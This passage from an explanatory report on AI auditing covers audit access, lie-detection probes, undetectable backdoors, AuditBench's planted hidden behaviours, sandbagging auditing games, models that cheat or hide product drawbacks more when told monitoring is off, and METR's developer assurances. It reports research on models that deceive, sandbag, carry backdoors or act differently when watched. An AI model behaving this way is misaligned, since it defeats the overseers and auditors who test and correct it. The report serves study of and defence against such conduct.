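| Adult dataset, high earners | 0.075 | 2,751, mostly no verdict | 2,757, mostly no verdict | 2,512, mostly no verdict |

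When the audit covered everyone, logits saved 70% of the queries in California and 60% on the Adult dataset, while scores (the model's probabilities) saved 8% and 51%. When it covered only high earners, the savings were inconsistent. The Adult dataset had only 3,362 high earners to test, and their gap was close to the limit, so the audit usually ended without a verdict whatever access the auditor had. Using all 3,362 decisions gave the right verdict every time, but the sequential audit did so in only 20% of runs.

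In the easiest case, being allowed to stop early reduced the number of queries far more than access to logits did. Stopping early cut the number from 4,000 to 191, and logits then cut it by another 114.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues also acknowledge that audits using scores or logits test a different gap from audits using decisions, which complicates the savings. Suppose a tool flags half the women and half the men, but gives flagged women a score of 0.95, flagged men 0.55 and everyone else 0.1. The gap in decisions is zero, but the gap in average scores is 0.2. A limit of 0.05 on decisions has no exact equivalent for logits, so the researchers had to choose a separate limit. In the comparison covering everyone, all the models broke the legal limit, so a test that declared violations too readily would have looked just as good.

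Savings of 60% or 70% in queries are compatible with the small benefit of access that Goyal and colleagues found, because even a small gain in accuracy can require many more queries. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries, so reducing an error from 0.04 to 0.03 takes nearly 1.8 times as many.

### When the auditor gets records instead of queries

Auditors of public services often cannot query the model, and privacy rules limit what data they receive. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models with three kinds of data: aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. One model predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and the other predicted whether people on low incomes in New York had public health insurance.

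The researchers first measured the racial gap in each model's predictions with the full audit data, repeating this over 100 random splits of the records. They then reduced or altered the data and counted how many of the new estimates fell inside the original 95% interval. They also created versions with a large gap by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

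Aggregate statistics worked well. For each group, the auditor received only the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind, which are enough to calculate the gap. To protect individuals, the data holder can add random noise to these counts, a method called *differential privacy*. The privacy budget, *ε*, controls the amount of noise. In this experiment, the noise changed each count by 1/*ε* on average, which is 2 people at *ε* = 0.5 and 20 at *ε* = 0.05.

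With the full audit data (7,750 people in Georgia and about 66,500 in New York), every estimate at *ε* = 0.5 stayed inside the original interval. At *ε* = 0.05, between 63% and 99% did. Noise matters more when the counts are small, and with 1,000 people an auditor needed an *ε* of about 0.5 for reliable results. An auditor who has only aggregates cannot investigate further. For example, they cannot assess results for older Black women using counts that only compare Black and White patients.

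Individual records with outputs allow such follow-up questions, but common privacy measures made the estimates less reliable:

- *Fewer records.* Sharing only 30% of the records reduced the proportion of estimates inside the interval to 68% on average. For a true gap of 0.07, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, suggested that the model disadvantaged the wrong group.
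- *Fewer fields.* Deleting fields does no harm if the model's outputs come with the records. If the auditor has to send the shortened records to the model, the answers can change. Estimates for the insurance model became unreliable once two or three of its least important fields were missing.
- *Gaps in the records.* When 1% of the values in the five most important fields were missing, but only for the disadvantaged group, 72% of estimates stayed inside the interval.
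- *Synthetic records.* A program can learn the patterns in real records and generate artificial people to share instead. At most 7% of the resulting estimates fell inside the interval, and for the models with large gaps fewer than 1% did.

Synthetic records were the most misleading because they tended to hide gaps. With records from one generator, PrivBayes, the groups appeared to be treated equally whether the real gap was small or large. If a hospital gave an auditor synthetic records to protect patients' privacy, the auditor could wrongly conclude that a biased tool was fair. If the auditor only needs the size of the gap, counts from the real patients with noise added would protect privacy and give a far better estimate.

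Without the model's outputs, the auditor had to train a copy of the model on some of the records and measure the gap in the copy. This worked as well as having the outputs when the same number of records was left for the measurement, but for the parole model, Zaccour and colleagues estimate that the auditor would need about 160% more records in total. The copy was also more sensitive to flaws in the data. With 1% of values missing for the disadvantaged group, only 25% of estimates stayed inside the interval. The auditor also had to know the model's type and settings, which a developer unwilling to share outputs may also withhold.

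### Falsified answers

All these estimates assume that the outputs are genuine. In the second task, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who received a query *x* but reported the model's response to a different input. The developer chose a similar case for which the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The developer falsified half the answers this way, and the probe had to identify the false ones in small classifiers it had not seen before.

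The researchers scored the probe by its AUROC, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, the same measure as the discrimination score for Epic's sepsis model. A detector gives every answer a suspicion score, and the auditor flags answers above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more falsified answers but also flags more honest ones. The curve plots the share of falsified answers caught against the share of honest answers flagged at every threshold. The area under it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

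With decisions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Each classifier followed its own rule, and a "yes" alone doesn't show which input produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the decision.

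The result for logits depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the developer picked the most similar case with the opposite decision, without matching its confidence. These cases lay close to the model's boundary between "yes" and "no", so their logits were close to zero, and an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the logit alone.

A more determined developer could also defeat the probe. The activations in the experiment were real but came from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect several layers of activations to be harder to fake than one answer, but they did not test a developer who faked them. An auditor who can run the model independently does not have to rely on reported answers.

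### Lies, and how well detectors transfer

The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, which makes them closer to the hospital's product than the small classifiers are. The models had answered whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Llama, for example, otherwise identified Bishkek as a city but described it as a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine when told to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

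The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probe. "Outputs" means the reply text and a summary of its log-probabilities, and "one layer" adds the hidden layer nearest the output.

| Model | Outputs, 100 replies | Outputs, 3,000 replies | One layer, 100 replies | One layer, 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
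| Llama 70B | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 replies plus access to one hidden layer scored higher (0.92) than 3,000 replies alone (0.90). The number of replies needed to make up for the missing layer varied widely between models. On Gemma, the two combinations scored almost the same, so the layer made up for about 2,900 replies. On Mistral, 3,000 replies alone scored higher than 100 with the layer, and the auditor needed about 180 replies with the layer to match that score. On Qwen, no number of replies the researchers tried made up for the missing layer. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

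Each further hidden layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. Log-probabilities partly substituted for the hidden layer. With 3,000 replies, the text alone scored 0.86 on average, and adding log-probabilities raised this to 0.90. On Mistral, log-probabilities added slightly more than the first hidden layer did.

The comparison may exaggerate the value of activations for two reasons. First, the probe received the text only as compressed word counts, so it could not really read the replies. A person could have caught the lie about Bishkek by checking the text against an atlas. Second, the text given to the probe left out the instruction to deceive, but the language model saw that instruction, and its activations may have carried traces of it. A probe trained on those activations may partly have learned to recognise the instruction instead of the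 lie.

The results on new kinds of lie fit this explanation. In one new test, the model falsely told a user with a harmful purpose that it didn't know an answer. In another, it picked a wrong answer to a harmful question, and in a third it misdescribed its own character. With full access and 3,000 replies, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the old lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the wrong answers to harmful questions, the probe for Llama scored 0.49 with every layer, no better than chance, and 0.57 with only text and log-probabilities. Whenever the probe had access to hidden layers, training it on more of the old lies made its average performance on the new ones slightly worse.

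A drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.67 is worse in practice than it sounds. Suppose the suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 then catches about 83% of lies, one with 0.92 catches 37%, and one with 0.67 catches 4%.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with simpler probes on another model, Gemma 2 9B. A general-purpose probe averaged 0.69 over ten collections of deceptive replies. Picking the best probe for each collection raised the average to 0.80, but this required already knowing which replies were deceptive. Probes trained on examples from the same collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Activations therefore seem to contain a usable signal for each kind of deception, but a probe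 trained on one kind may miss another. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind they are worried about and train a probe for it.

Lying on instruction may also differ from lying learned in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four detectors: another language model that reads the reasoning trace, a classifier that uses log-probabilities, and two activation probes. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, for which 0.5 is again chance. When models lied on instruction, the log-probability classifier and both probes scored between 0.81 and 0.85.

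Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The scores of the log-probability classifier and the older activation probe fell to about 0.5, and a newer probe's fell to 0.65. Only the method that reads reasoning traces still scored high, at 0.82. The comparison favours that method, because the researchers had used reasoning traces to confirm that these models held the beliefs they denied. Still, an auditor with activations but no reasoning traces would have done worse here than one with reasoning traces alone.

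Better training data can recover much of the loss. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations covering many kinds of falsehood, and designed some of the probes to take input from several layers and many words at once. They tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task alongside the one the user gave them. On one benchmark, the best probe scored an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model given only the agents' actions.

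The difference was much larger at a low rate of false alarms. When 1% of harmless steps triggered false alarms, one probe on the largest Qwen model tested caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspect steps than a strong text monitor did. The text monitor had no access to the agents' reasoning, so the comparison does not show that probes beat a monitor that has it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked eight specially trained models whether they had a particular hidden goal. True and false denials can be worded identically, so an auditor with only that text cannot tell them apart. Their probe scored above 0.90 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. Seven of the eight models came from the collection on which Cooney and colleagues had found activation probes weak, though the two studies used different measures.

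A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A developer could offer this test through an ordinary interface without revealing activations. But on the agents with a secret second task, the probes did better than the models' answers about themselves.

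Even a perfect lie detector would miss most of the risk in the hospital's message-sorting tool, because lie detection methods look for statements that conflict with what the model treats as true. A model that has wrongly learned that a patient's description of chest pain is harmless would label the message "routine" without lying. The hospital can find that error only by comparing the label with a physician's.

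## How much does access matter when a model may hide something?

A hospital that measures the gap between two groups of patients knows which number it wants. An auditor who suspects hidden behaviour has to guess both what the model does and which inputs make it do so. Suppose a message-sorting tool labels messages as routine whenever they mention one company's blood thinner. The developer may have wanted this, someone may have tampered with the training data, or the model may have picked up the habit by accident. Let *q* be the share of the auditor's queries that set off the behaviour, and *r* the chance that the auditor recognises it when it appears. The chance of finding it in *n* queries is

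*P*(found) = 1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ

If one message in 1,000 mentions the drug, and the auditor mistakes nine in ten of the wrong labels for ordinary errors, *qr* is 1 in 10,000. The auditor then needs about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding the behaviour. An auditor who already suspected that the drug was the trigger could write a few messages about it and find out within minutes. Deeper access can help the auditor find inputs that trigger the behaviour, or show that an odd answer was not an ordinary error.

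Cen and Alur say one advantage of query audits is that the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only for the inputs the auditor tried.

### A limit on every audit

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model can have hidden behaviour that no practical audit would find. A *backdoor* is a mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The bank tests the model on its own data and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the company can get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits in the amount requested, and it could sell this service to applicants.

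Let *h* be a model from honest training and *h*′ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *A* that an auditor could run in a feasible amount of time,

|*P*(*A* flags *h*′) − *P*(*A* flags *h*)| is negligible,

which means that the difference shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. An audit that flags 5% of honest models would also flag about 5% of backdoored ones.

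A malicious developer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who can only query it. The method uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a key can produce but a program can check. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. The auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ.

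Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but only for two learning methods, random Fourier features and a way of training a simple network with one hidden layer. Both methods start by drawing random numbers. The malicious developer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers, in a way that no known efficient test can detect.

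The proofs assume that the developer sets out to deceive, that the auditor has limited computing power, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They do not imply that ordinary models contain backdoors or that accidental flaws are undetectable. The result for auditors who have the weights does not cover the way developers train large language models, but it does rule out any general guarantee that close inspection of a finished model will reveal whatever its developer hid.

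Some remedies work without detecting the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company ran the training correctly, though this is much harder if the bank also relies on the company to design the training. The bank could also add random noise to each application to disrupt the altered digits, but it would need to know roughly how large the alterations are. Further training may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive it.

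Data poisoning is different because the attacker controls some training examples but not the training itself. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor installed only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have this kind of protection, because the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If a training program can install a secret rule from 10,000 labeled examples, a defender with 10,000 such examples can learn the rule by running the same program.

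Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's models followed a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, which the weights alone do not provide. Kaneko tried software that searches a model for likely triggers. It produced good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but usually failed with ten. In the hospital's case, someone would first have to notice that the blood thinner was involved.

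### The case against relying on queries

The theorem limits every auditor, however much access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* makes the more practical argument that auditors with only queries do much worse than they could. Its main premises are these:

1. A model can receive far too many different inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and ordinary test sets have missed backdoors and other rare failures.
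2. The results depend on the inputs the auditor picks. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.
3. Queries show the system only as a whole. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, the auditor cannot tell whether the model behind it would still give that answer.
4. Explanations based on outputs alone are unreliable. When a language model explains its decision, the explanation often does not match how it reached the decision.
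5. Access to the internals allows more powerful searches. Auditors can use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail. They can also alter its activations directly, without first finding an input that would produce the same change, or train it further to bring out dormant abilities.

Casper and colleagues conclude that when an audit calls for more scrutiny, the auditor needs access to the model's internals and to information about how the developer built it.

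*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a mathbabe blog post by a professional algorithm auditor, defends auditing without access to a system's internals. It argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that whoever has to fix the problem should find out why. The author also uses all the historical data available instead of invented inputs, and so sees how a system treated real people.

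This answers the premise about explanations well, and it also works well for harms that leave a record, such as a risk score that underestimated how ill Black patients were. It is less convincing for hidden behaviour, because historical data include only the triggers that have already come up, and a new model has no history. mathbabe does not mind how a system reasons as long as it *consistently* passes the tests, but a hidden trigger would make past results a poor guide to future ones.

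Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deception, points out that a model may also recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deleted the parts of OpenAI o3's reasoning traces where it speculated about being tested. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An outsider with ordinary query access cannot edit a model's reasoning, so Apollo Research asks developers to give evaluators unedited reasoning traces, fine-tuning access, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. By default, outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers had.

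Apollo Research would benefit from these rules, since it does this kind of testing. The o3 result is still good evidence that testing a model through queries can make it look safer than it is. But the researchers already knew which misbehaviour they were counting, so the result does not show that deeper access helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

### An investigator with different tools

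Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested that question directly in *AuditBench* by making 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, flattering users, or inventing citations about AI safety. The models were also trained not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

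The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025. It could always chat with the model under test and change that model's standing instructions, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right.

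| Extra tool | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
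| Summaries of test conversations written by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only queries, but of unusual kinds that some interfaces do not allow. Whether access to the internals helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Half learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The models in each half then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

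On models taught from documents with the weaker training, the five tools that used activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models taught from conversations with the weaker training, the rate hardly changed, at 33.5% with chat and 34.4% with the tools. After the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for conversations.

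The best query tool succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models taught from documents. All four groups were the same size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models taught from conversations. The tool has a model continue plain text, which probably works well on models that learned from plain text. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a commercial model would not know which group the model most resembled.

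The most effective tool also varied by behaviour. In one group, chat revealed a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts raised this to 8, and one that describes activations in words raised it to 14. Two of the query tools reached 15. None of the tools that used activations helped to find the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers, but a tool that made the model write the user's messages did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on this clue. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

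### From evidence to a correct finding

Sheshadri and colleagues checked in advance whether the tools' outputs contained useful evidence. Some tools that did well on that check didn't help the investigator. To succeed, the investigator has to use the tool, notice the relevant part of its output and form the right hypothesis. If a tool reveals the behaviour 90% of the time it is used, but the investigator uses it in only a third of runs, it can lead to success in at most 30% of all runs.

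Lack of use was a problem, since the investigator never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Some behaviours in the models taught from documents came out reliably with the helper, but the investigator found them in only about 15% of runs without it. When the investigator could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

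Other tools distracted the investigator. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as when it had only chat, and many of its questions followed up ideas from the summaries. This made some behaviours easier to identify and others harder. The investigator identified the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Models whose activations had been pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

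Even clear evidence did not always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. In the formula at the start, *q* was high in these cases but *r* was low.

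A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when it was new, would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect good investigators to need less help with their tools. GPT-6 Astra needed little help in Liu and Yang's clinical tests, but there it was told what kinds of flaw to look for, unlike the investigator in AuditBench.

How researchers build the test models also affects which tools seem to work. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities or leave unnatural traces in its activations. Damage can make a tool seem less effective than it would be on a real product, and obvious traces can make it seem more effective. In 19 small models from an earlier study, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general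 knowledge (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly).

Researchers also built models with biases that would worry a hospital, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women or choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Again, an automated auditor's success in finding these biases varied with how well the models had kept their original abilities and style. The success rates in AuditBench are therefore useful for comparing tools on its 56 models, but not for estimating how often an audit would catch a problem in a commercial model.

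### Models that underperform on purpose

Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the experiment could not measure how often investigators would wrongly flag a clean model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a blinded game that included clean models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Sandbagging* means that a model conceals what it can do, for example to score low on a test of dangerous abilities.

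A team of three or four auditors received five models. They did not know that two underperformed on purpose and three were benign. For comparison, they had one small model they knew to be honest. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and run probes on the activations, but they could not use gradients or train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few correct examples.

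| Model | What it did | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one cybersecurity task | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors classified only Oak correctly. They wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. In the second phase, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but wrongly cleared Oak, so they got two out of five right. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages probably overstate how sure the auditors were.

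The false alarms came mainly from prompting. The auditors expected the right prompt to sharply improve a model that was holding back, but benign models often improved as much, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Automated tools for reading transcripts also flagged harmless quirks as signs of deceit. The model Yew was in effect the small model the auditors used as their trusted comparison, with inactive parts added that made it look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to do better, so Yew's ordinary mistakes seemed suspicious.

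The auditors had the weights throughout, so the first phase does not test query access. Their activation probes pointed to deception in Cedar across many tasks, but the same kind of probe also reacted to harmless habits of wording in other models. The auditors had no reliable way to tell deception from harmless wording, so they gave the probes little weight and missed Cedar. A signal in the activations is useful only if the auditor knows when to trust it, as was also true of the lie detectors in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

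The rise from one correct answer to two is weak evidence about the value of training access, because only one team took part and it had more time as well as more access in the second phase. The details of what training revealed are more informative than the number of correct answers.

### Training a model in order to audit it

One worked example should teach little to a model that cannot do a task, but it may cause a model that is holding back to suddenly perform at full strength. In the second phase, the auditors therefore took a problem that a model had struggled with, trained the model repeatedly on a stronger model's correct solution, and gave it the whole test again. Cedar improved strongly on one test after another, and the auditors changed their minds about it.

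The auditors ran out of time before trying this on the cybersecurity task. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they believe would have persuaded the auditors. That rise overstated Oak's underperformance, which was only about 13 points. Training on other tasks had revealed nothing about Oak. To catch a model that holds back on a particular task, an auditor may have to train it on a correct solution to that task.

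Benign models improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. The trusted comparison model also gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning game. No single threshold for improvement would have separated the models that were hiding something from those that had just learned.

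An auditor does not always need to know whether a model was hiding an ability or the first test failed to bring it out. If a regulator wants to know how well a model could carry out a cyberattack, the score after training is the relevant one in either case. Training on one example restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a remedy for the near future, even though it is an imperfect way to detect sandbagging. They caution that they built the underperformance into the models directly, and that a model that reasons about when to hold back might resist the training.

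Training can also test whether a model *would* do something harmful, which is a different question from whether it can. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, wanted to expose models that behave well only because they think someone is watching. If an auditor simply tells such a model that monitoring is off, it may suspect a trap. They therefore trained models on invented documents that made the claim believable, such as accounts of a technical fault in the monitoring system. They then measured

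*G* = *P*(misbehaves | told monitoring is off) − *P*(misbehaves | monitoring on)

before and after the training. A general increase in bad behaviour would raise both terms, so a wider gap *G* suggests that the model had been holding back because of the monitoring.

When Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant and was told that monitoring was off, it hid a product's drawbacks from customers in 11% of conversations before the training and 90% after it. On programming tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 cheated in 16% of attempts before the training and 58% after it when told that monitoring was off. It never cheated in 100 attempts with monitoring on. Across the main results, the training widened the gap between behavior with monitoring off and on by 24 to 68 percentage points, although some combinations of claim and documents had no clear effect.

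Haroen and colleagues first looked among 13 open models for natural examples of a concealed tendency and found none that reliably showed one. So they instructed two models to pursue a goal and conceal it, and used a third that other researchers had trained to seek high scores. The experiment shows that the method can expose a concealed tendency when there is one, but it does not measure how common such tendencies are.

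The training also often damaged the models' reasoning, which the researchers had to repair with an extra training step. In another set of programming tasks, the rate of cheating *with* monitoring on rose from 3% to 32%, so the training had changed how the model behaved as well as what it believed. Haroen and colleagues treat a wider gap as evidence of a concealed tendency, but they do not treat an unchanged gap as evidence that there is none.

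For either method, fine-tuning access without the weights would be enough, as long as the auditor could choose the training examples and had time for several runs.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

Access to the internals helped little in these experiments when the auditors could not reliably interpret what they saw. Training access helped more because it came with a method that forced a visible change in behaviour. For some hidden behaviours, information about the training data may be more useful than either. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that queries did not reveal a narrowly triggered loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured, and seldom did even when the auditor knew. Screening the training data worked better than querying the model.

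How far a hospital should trust an audit that found nothing depends on how often such an audit misses. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × *P*(clean result | something hidden) / *P*(clean result | nothing hidden)

Suppose the hospital starts with a 10% suspicion (odds of 1 to 9) that a model hides something. It hires an investigator who finds hidden behaviour 58% of the time, the best overall rate in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. If the investigator finds nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.42 and the suspicion falls to about 4.5%. If the investigator could only chat with the model and had a success rate of 35.5%, finding nothing would lower the suspicion to 6.7%. If the better investigator also wrongly flagged 40% of models that hide nothing, finding nothing would lower it only to 7.2%.

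The test of average error that needed 149 messages was far more informative, because a tool that exceeded the 2% limit had at most a 5% chance of passing. All of these detection rates for hidden behaviour come from flaws that researchers planted, so no comparable figure exists for commercial models. An auditor who reports a clean result should therefore also report how often the same team, with the same tools and hours, found planted flaws in similar models, and how often it reported flaws in models that had none.

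## What must the developer disclose before a test result can be interpreted?

An auditor can have an excellent record of finding planted flaws and still misread a commercial model's score, because the score depends on facts about training and testing that only the developer knows. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of long programming tasks. Roughly,

score = ability − what the model held back − what the testers failed to bring out + what it gained by cheating

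A model with an ability of 40% would get this score if the last three terms were zero. So would a model with an ability of 70% that held back 30 points, or one with an ability of 25% that gained 15 points by cheating. Running more tasks would measure the 40% score more precisely, but the auditor still could not tell which of these models they were testing, even with a complete report of the prompts, settings and number of trials.

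### The assurances behind one evaluation

METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, began asking for the missing facts systematically in 2025, when it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. In November 2025, METR published a summary of the assurances it had relied on for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

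METR wanted to know whether that model, or one that OpenAI might build in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep itself running outside human control. Its main measure was the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the model's successes and failures:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

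Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate of *h* was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR considered that far too short for the model to pose either danger, provided its true ability was not much greater than the test showed. The table lists what OpenAI told METR and what would follow if it were untrue.

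| METR's assumption | OpenAI's statement | What fails if the statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not make the evaluation misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress the relevant abilities | The time horizon as a measure of what the model can do |
| | OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The finding that the model did not underperform on purpose |
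| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming or tampering | Its abilities fit the trend expected from the computing power used in training | The use of experience with earlier models to judge this one |
| | There is no particular reason to think its reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | Confidence that a monitor would notice bad intentions |
| METR's results agree with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knows of nothing that directly contradicts the core results | The conclusion of low risk itself |
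| | OpenAI shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | The claim that testers got close to the model's best performance |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage work at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work | Confidence that the model did not tamper with OpenAI's evidence |
| | It performs no security-critical work without some human oversight | The expectation that a person could catch sabotage |
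| The six-month forecast rests on reasonable assumptions | OpenAI gave METR confidential information about them | The forecast that horizons would stay below 20 hours, though not the measurement of this model |

A developer may have good reasons to suppress an ability, for example to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. This makes the public version safer, but its low score does not show what someone could do with the model after training the ability back in. Suppression can also make a model less useful. The hospital's sorting tool might do badly on ordinary messages if the developer had trained the model to avoid medical judgments.

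METR could test whether the tools it knew about improved the model's performance. It allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. When it ran the model with OpenAI's own Codex software, the horizon appeared to drop below an hour. METR could not test tools it had never heard of, so it needed the assurance about elicitation. The word "drastically" leaves that assurance open to interpretation. If three undisclosed techniques each lengthened the horizon by half and their effects multiplied, together they would raise it from 2.7 to about 9 hours, and OpenAI might not have considered any one of them drastic.

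The assurance about contrary evidence covers only what the developer knows. Anthropic's first search of its own records, for example, missed one of the four break-ins described earlier. An assessor should therefore ask which records the developer searched as well as what it found.

The assessor also needs to hear about faults in the test itself, because someone with only query access can mistake a bug that lowers scores for a weaker model. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the version it had been testing was the final one. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR reran its tests and sent OpenAI a draft report two days after the warning.

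### What happens when training touches the reasoning

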